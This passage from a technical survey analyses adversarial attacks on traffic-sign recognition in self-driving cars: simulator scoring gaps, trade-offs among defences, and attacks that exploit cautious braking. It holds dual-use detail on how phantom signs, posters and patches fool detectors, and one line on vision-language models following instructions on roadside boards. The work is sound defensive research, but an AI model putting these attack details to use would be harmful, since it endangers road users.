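with a coefficient of 0.25 for running a stop sign, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian. If infractions rise in proportion to distance, driving farther now always raises the expected score.

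| Infractions on a completed route | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One stop sign run | 80 | 80 |
| One vehicle hit | 60 | 59 |
| One stop sign run and one vehicle hit | 48 | 51 |
| Five stop signs run | 33 | 44 |
| Twenty stop signs run | 1 | 17 |

In the current version, hitting a vehicle carries the same penalty as running 2.8 stop signs. In the earlier invented example, an assisted car ran 33 stop signs for each collision. With CARLA's coefficients, those 33 violations would account for 92% of the penalty and the collision for 8%. This may be reasonable if the score is meant to enforce the law, but not if it is meant to measure injuries. The coefficients are fixed weights, so closed-loop scoring still requires someone to choose weights, but for each result instead of each misreading.

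### What does a needless stop cost?

Neither version has an infraction for stopping without a reason. Three rules in version 2.1 can catch such a stop indirectly:

- A car that is slower than nearby traffic gets a penalty of up to 0.4, which CARLA calculates after each quarter of the route.
- A car that gets stuck in a scenario for four minutes gets a penalty of 0.4.
- If the car does nothing for 180 seconds, the route ends and the car loses the rest of its route completion.

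A short stop would barely change the score. If a car at 15 m/s brakes for a false stop sign, waits three seconds and accelerates again, it loses about 9 s. That lowers its average speed over 2.5 km, a quarter of a 10 km route, by about 5%. The score would fall sharply only if another vehicle hit the car, which can't happen if the simulated drivers behind always brake in time.

Running a real stop sign, by contrast, takes 20 points off the score for an otherwise perfect route. To maximise this score, an engineer would lower the confidence threshold and accept many false stop signs. The software would then look safer by this score but be easier to attack with a false sign.

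Other tests on the same simulator have different gaps. *SimLingo* (2025) reports that Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, leaves the minimum-speed rule out of its driving score. Bench2Drive reports speed relative to other traffic as a separate "efficiency" figure. It also has a comfort measure that includes a limit of about 4 m/s² on braking, so hard braking for a false sign could show up in that measure. Longest6, the set of routes that Schreier and colleagues used, sets the stop sign multiplier to 1.0, as *LangProp* (2024) points out, so a car can run every stop sign without losing points.

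Bench2Drive also reports a success rate for a group of routes called "traffic signs". Zimmerlin and colleagues' software completed 82% of these without an infraction, compared with 94% for the program used to train it. This success rate is closer to what a test of sign recognition needs, but a car can read every sign correctly and still fail a route by hitting something.

### One planner, one simulator

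A score that depends on a planner also reflects the planner's faults. The first version of PlanT, which Schreier and colleagues used for all 16 detectors, ignored stop signs and still drove as well as the expert program on CARLA's first leaderboard. Gerstenecker and colleagues found a similar problem in its successor, which reacted to the cones at roadworks and ignored the warning sign in front of them. When the researchers removed the cones and left the sign, the car did not react to the obstruction. A tester who used this planner to weight errors would give no weight to missing the warning sign.

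Li and Yang accept that results hold only for the planner that produced them, and advise testing the planner thoroughly first. A carmaker can use its own planner, which makes the weights relevant to its cars but prevents comparison with other makes. A regulator comparing cars would need a common planner, or several, and with several could check whether the ranking of errors stays the same from one planner to another.

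The simulated world can also distort the result, so SysAdv's simulations used detection rates from a real road. DiffSign's simulations showed that closed-loop testing is useful, because two posters that both fooled the detector had opposite effects on whether the car stopped.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on the camera images of two driving programs in the CARLA simulator, using blur, electrical interference and ghost objects. The driving score fell by up to 99%. This is strong evidence that the attacks disrupted these two programs, but all the tests used a single 1,130 m route. The total score doesn't show whether the car failed because it missed something real or reacted to something false. To tell these apart, a tester needs the separate list of infractions, plus a record of needless braking that CARLA does not keep.

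Small effects are hard to detect in such scores. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that Zimmerlin and colleagues submitted identical software to the 2.0 leaderboard several times and got results more than one point apart, when the highest score was 6.8. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, running one stop sign lowers the average score by about 0.09 points. The effect of an attack on a few signs could easily be hidden by variation between runs, so a tester should use short scenes with one sign each and repeat them with and without the attack.

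Closed-loop testing is slow. Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics card to run a single detector through the 36 routes, but only about four minutes to calculate its open-loop scores. Testing one detector against ten attacks would take a month in the closed loop and 40 minutes in the open loop. A tester can use MDR and FSR, with the stop line added, to find the errors that call for hard or long braking, and then simulate those. The tester should also simulate a sample of the remaining errors, in case the formulas have missed something dangerous.

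## Which defences reduce one error by adding another?

Most defences make a car either more or less likely to report a sign, so they reduce one error and increase another, as a change in the confidence threshold does. A defence that adds information, such as a map, can improve on this trade-off, but the result still depends on what the car does when its sources conflict.

### Agreement over several frames

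A stop sign projected for 0.4 s reliably fooled a Tesla. At 20 frames a second, a tracker that waits for ten detections in a row would reject such a sign, because it fills only about eight frames. The stop sign in the billboard test was visible for 0.5 s, or ten frames, and could still be accepted. Waiting for ten detections instead of four also delays the response to every real sign by 0.3 s. If a car at 15 m/s first detects a stop sign 30 m away, this delay raises the deceleration needed to stop at the sign from 4.4 to 5.4 m/s².

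A single missed frame restarts a count of consecutive detections, so requiring seven detections in any ten frames works better. The table gives the chance that an object passes each rule in one attempt, assuming the frames are independent.

| Object (share of frames in which the detector reports it) | 4 in a row | 10 in a row | 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign (90%) | 66% | 35% | 99% |
| Advertisement that resembles a sign (20%) | 0.2% | Almost 0 | 0.1% |
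| DiffSign's false stop sign in sunshine (85.4%) | 53% | 21% | 95% |

The seven-in-ten rule separates real signs from chance resemblances very well, but it hardly affects DiffSign's poster, which the detector mistakes for a sign almost as consistently as it detects a real one. The rule also hardly affects misread signs, because attackers average their patterns over many views so that the network repeats its error from frame to frame.

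### Remembering a sign

Sign memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, as the memorization formulas showed. A carmaker could make appearing attacks less effective by deleting a stored sign when the camera has a clear view of an empty roadside. The three production cars with sign memory that Wang and colleagues tested apparently did not do this, since they kept a sign until they had passed the empty spot.

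Deleting signs this way would let an attacker erase a real stop sign from the car's memory with a sticker that works only at close range, even if the car had read the sign correctly from farther away. A parked lorry that blocks the view could have the same effect if the software mistook the blocked view for a missing sign.

### Checking the map

Suppose the camera misses 5% of signs, the map lacks 4%, and the two errors are independent. If the car obeys every sign found in either source, it misses only 0.2% of signs. If it obeys only signs found in both, it misses 8.8%, but it also obeys fewer false signs. Under the first rule, a poster or an outdated map entry is enough to create a false sign, while under the second a poster works only where the map already has a sign of that type.

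Neither rule suits roadworks. Temporary signs are not on the map, so a car that requires both sources would miss all of them. If workers have moved a stop sign, a car that accepts either source may stop twice.

A carmaker could instead choose a rule for each kind of conflict between the map and the camera. The car could stop at a mapped stop sign even if the camera does not detect it, and treat a detected stop sign as doubtful if it is not on the map. If the mapped limit is 50 and the camera reads 80, the car could keep its speed until it has more evidence. This protects well against missing hidden permanent signs, but the car still depends on the camera for new and temporary ones.

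Radio messages from other vehicles could provide another check. The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) argues that these messages might give attackers fewer opportunities but would not eliminate phantom attacks.

### A detector for projected signs

Nassi and colleagues, who made a Tesla brake for projected images, also built a detector for them called GhostBusters. *Phantom of the ADAS* describes it as a committee of four small networks, each of which examines one property of a detected sign:

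- **Light:** a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real sign reflects.
- **Surface:** bricks or leaves show through a projection.
- **Context:** this network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- **Depth:** as the car moves, a real sign shifts against its background, but a projection shifts together with the wall it is on.

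A fifth network combines the results of the other four. Nassi and colleagues kept those four separate because a single network would rely mainly on brightness, the easiest clue, and an attacker would then need to imitate only that.

They trained the committee on real signs filmed at night and on signs projected onto nine surfaces. At a threshold where the committee rejected no real signs, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network. It reduced the attack's average success against seven sign detectors from about 90% to less than 1%. They also tried eight white-box attacks on the committee, and it withstood them much better than any of its members did alone.

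When this detector raises a false alarm, the car discards a real sign and so misses it. The detector raised no false alarms in testing, but the test set had only 5,108 images, including the phantoms, so the true rate could still be one in 1,700 or higher. The researchers also chose the threshold to make the rate zero, and it would probably be higher on unfamiliar roads.

GhostBusters would probably do much worse against a printed poster. A poster reflects light as a real sign does, can have a smooth surface and can hang from a pole, so it would have no obvious feature that any of the four networks could use to distinguish it from a real sign.

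### A guarantee against hiding patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a given size can cause a particular error. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first certified defence against hiding attacks on object detectors. Alongside an ordinary detector, it runs a network that estimates only whether each part of the image contains an object. If this network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. For a certified object, the system always produces either a box or an alert.

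The proof relies on the fact that each of the network's outputs depends only on a window of 33 by 33 pixels. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels can therefore affect at most 64 of the 2,304 outputs for a typical image. Because the network replaces negative values with zero, an attacker can push those 64 outputs no lower than zero. The software sets the affected outputs to zero for every possible position of the patch, and certifies the object if enough evidence of it always remains. The certification holds even against an attacker who knows the entire defence.

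Xiang and Mittal tested the system with YOLO v4 on KITTI, a collection of road images with labelled vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. They certified only 30.6% of objects against patches far from the object, 10.9% against nearby patches and 2.1% against patches on the object itself. A sticker on a traffic sign is a patch of this last kind. An attack on an uncertified object may still fail, but the system doesn't guarantee it.

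The system also raised false alerts on 1.7% of unaltered KITTI images. Across three image collections and two detectors, the rate ranged from 0.9% to 4.0%. At 20 frames a second, a 1.7% rate produces about 20 false alerts a minute, far too many for a car to brake each time. Lowering the threshold in the additional network certifies more objects but causes more false alerts.

Xiang and Mittal suggest an extension to counter false signs, in which a robust classifier checks each box and removes those that contain only background. If a patch fills most of a box, the classifier may still give the box a wrong label. They consider this acceptable because a patch has no correct label, but it is not acceptable for traffic signs, where the patch could be a poster that the car takes for a stop sign.

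*ObjectSeeker* (2022) replaces the alerts with extra detections. It runs the detector on the original image and on 120 copies, each with everything on one side of a line blanked out, and merges the results. If one copy removes the patch but leaves enough of the object, the detector still finds the object. In a test on everyday photographs, ObjectSeeker certified 18.0% of objects against a patch on the object. DetectorGuard certified 12.0% and raised false alerts on 5.2% of the images. However, each extra copy is another chance for the detector to report a sign that isn't there. The method also needed eight graphics cards and other optimisations to reach 25 frames a second.

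### Stronger defences from 2025 and 2026

The best recent guarantee for traffic signs, from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026), protects against misreading. The method covers parts of a sign with one or two masks at a time. If the network gives the right answer for all 666 combinations, no patch that fits under one mask can change the result. At first this certified only 4.8% of German signs, because a mask over the centre hides the digits of a speed limit. Training the network on masked signs raised the share to 60.0%.

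The defence also caused new errors on unaltered signs.

| | Misread without a patch | Misread with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 0.8% | 23.4% |
| Network trained on masked signs, with the defence | 6.3% | 14.3% |

By these figures, the defence reduces the total number of misread signs only if more than about 38% of the signs on the road carry a patch. The patches in this test were digital, and Saxena and colleagues had designed them against networks without the defence. A better attack would lower that threshold, but even if every patch fooled the ordinary network and the defence worked only for the certified 60%, it would be about 8%. The guarantee also applies only to a single square patch covering 2.4% of the image.

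Defences against false signs can do even more harm by removing real ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested the DiffSign attack against three programs that find and remove suspicious patches. NutNet stopped the most attacks but still let 44% succeed, and with it the detector found only 4% of real signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of real signs but let 83% of attacks succeed. SAC let 58% succeed. DiffSign's pictures look so much like ordinary images that these programs tend to remove both fake and real signs, or neither.

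The study suggests making networks rely more on the text of a sign. An attacker would then have to include readable text, and people would be more likely to notice the fake.

To counter attacks that hide signs, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses random numbers to generate a new set of slightly different detectors for each frame. The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defence except those numbers. It reports that AdROD outperformed five other defences in tests that included printed patches, and that a simulated car stopped safely at a stop sign with adversarial patches.

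Hidden stop signs and false objects can both get low scores, so AdROD distinguishes them by how much its detectors disagree. Running ten detectors on a small onboard computer cut the speed from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. At that rate, a car at 15 m/s travels 11 m in the 0.74 s needed to process four frames. A faster version switches on the full defence only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This version would probably not help with a sign hidden from the first frame, because the tracker would never have found it.

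Networks that combine vision and language may resist unfamiliar attacks better than conventional networks. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) adapted such models to driving tasks, including sign recognition. Attacks reduced their accuracy by less than 8% on average, compared with 33% to 74% for conventional networks. The paper also explored running these models alongside a car's existing software. But a model that can read may also follow instructions on a roadside board, a weakness that a conventional sign detector does not have.

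*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a physical test of a related method. With printed bars over about 19% of a real 35 mph sign, four networks gave 12 correct readings out of 16 with the defence and 6 without it. The test used only four photographs, all taken within 4.6 m of the sign. It did not cover attackers with direct access to the defended network, which the paper leaves to future work.

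Voting among networks can turn a misread sign into a missed one. Gao and colleagues define majority voting as giving no output unless more than half of the networks agree. Missing a sign may be safer than misreading it if the wrong reading would have been a higher speed limit, but not if the sign was a stop sign.

### What should the car do when it is unsure?

A car can slow down while it checks a doubtful sign, rather than stopping for it or ignoring it. Suppose a car at 15 m/s detects a possible stop sign 45 m ahead and needs one more second to confirm it. If it keeps its speed, it then has 30 m left and must brake at 3.8 m/s² to stop at the sign. If it slows at 2 m/s² during that second, it has 31 m left at 13 m/s and needs to brake at only 2.7 m/s².

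If the sign is false, the car has slowed by 2 m/s. By the relation from the following-car example, a following driver who reacts after 1.5 s loses 3 m of gap, compared with 22.5 m if the car had braked to a stop.

A mild response also changes how certain the car must be before it acts. In this invented example, the penalty is 10 for ignoring a real stop sign and 1 for stopping at a false one. The penalty for slowing gently is 0.05 if the sign is false and 0.5 if it is real, because the car may not confirm a real sign in time to stop.

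| Available responses | Ignore the sign | Slow gently | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore or stop | Below 9% | – | Above 9% |
| Ignore, slow or stop | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 66% | Above 66% |

With the third option, the car responds mildly to much weaker evidence of a sign but needs much stronger evidence before it stops. This can reduce the harm from both missed and false signs without a better detector. If the car is unsure about a sign that raises the speed limit, the mild response is not to accelerate.

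Xiang and Mittal suggest giving control back to the driver when the system detects an attack. This works only if the driver has enough time to take over. At 15 m/s, a driver who needs five seconds travels 75 m, which is farther than most of the detection distances in these experiments. Frequent false alerts would also teach drivers to ignore the requests. A driverless car can ask a remote assistant, but in Austin an assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus.

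The most drastic response to a suspected attack is to stop the car. Sahu and colleagues propose an alarm or a safe halt when their detector finds signs of an attack in the camera images. The detector compares images from overlapping cameras and successive frames, so it is suited to detecting interference with the cameras. It would probably miss a sticker on a sign, which looks much the same in every image. A false alarm that halts the car in a motorway lane also creates the danger the defence was meant to prevent.

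### Attacks that exploit caution

An attacker who wants to disrupt traffic may only need to make sign recognition uncertain. If a car raises an alert whenever someone tries to hide a sign, a failed hiding attack can still make it slow down or stop. The gentle response in the example starts at a probability of 0.5%, so even a poor imitation of a stop sign could trigger it.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes how an attacker could insert false signs into advertisements before printing, choosing each sign for the reaction it should cause. A false stop sign could cause sudden braking and a collision, and a false no-entry sign could divert traffic onto other roads. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses distorted pictures on the road that detectors mistake for vehicles. Surrounding vehicles brake and recalculate their routes, causing congestion. The man in Denver who trapped Waymo taxis with traffic cones exploited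 the same kind of caution without any adversarial pattern.

Engineers can limit how much a car slows for signs it has not confirmed. Without a limit, five posters in a row that each slow the car by 2 m/s would bring it from 15 to 5 m/s. A limit of 4 m/s would keep it at 11 m/s or above. But the limit also applies when the unconfirmed sign is real. A car that never confirms a stop sign would cross the line at 11 m/s, with 54% of its original kinetic energy.

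### The defences compared

In the table, M marks an effect that researchers measured and I marks one inferred from how the defence works. The measured figures come from different tests, so they cannot be ranked.

| Defence | Missed signs | False signs | Misread signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over frames | More, and later detection (I) | Fewer brief ones, little effect on posters (I) | Fewer brief ones (I) |
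| Sign memory | Fewer (I) | More, and they last longer (I) | Depends on whether later readings replace earlier ones (I) |
| Map or camera is enough | Fewer (I) | More (I) | Needs a rule for conflicts (I) |
| Map and camera must agree | More, especially at roadworks (I) | Fewer (I) | Fewer (I) |
| GhostBusters | None added in the test (M) | Projected signs: from about 90% to under 1% (M) | No effect (I) |
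| DetectorGuard | 2.1% of objects certified against a patch on them (M) | False alerts on 1.7% of images (M) | No guarantee (I) |
| ObjectSeeker | 18.0% of objects certified against a patch on them (M) | More (I) | Correct type certified for the same objects (M) |
| Training on masked signs | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | 14.3% instead of 23.4% with a patch, 6.3% instead of 0.8% without (M) |
| NutNet | 96% of real signs missed (M) | 44% of attacks still succeed (M) | Unknown |
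| AdROD | Fewer (M) | Possibly more (I) | Probably fewer (I) |
| Slowing gently when unsure | Less harm from each (I) | More reactions, less harm from each (I) | Less harm if the car does not accelerate (I) |
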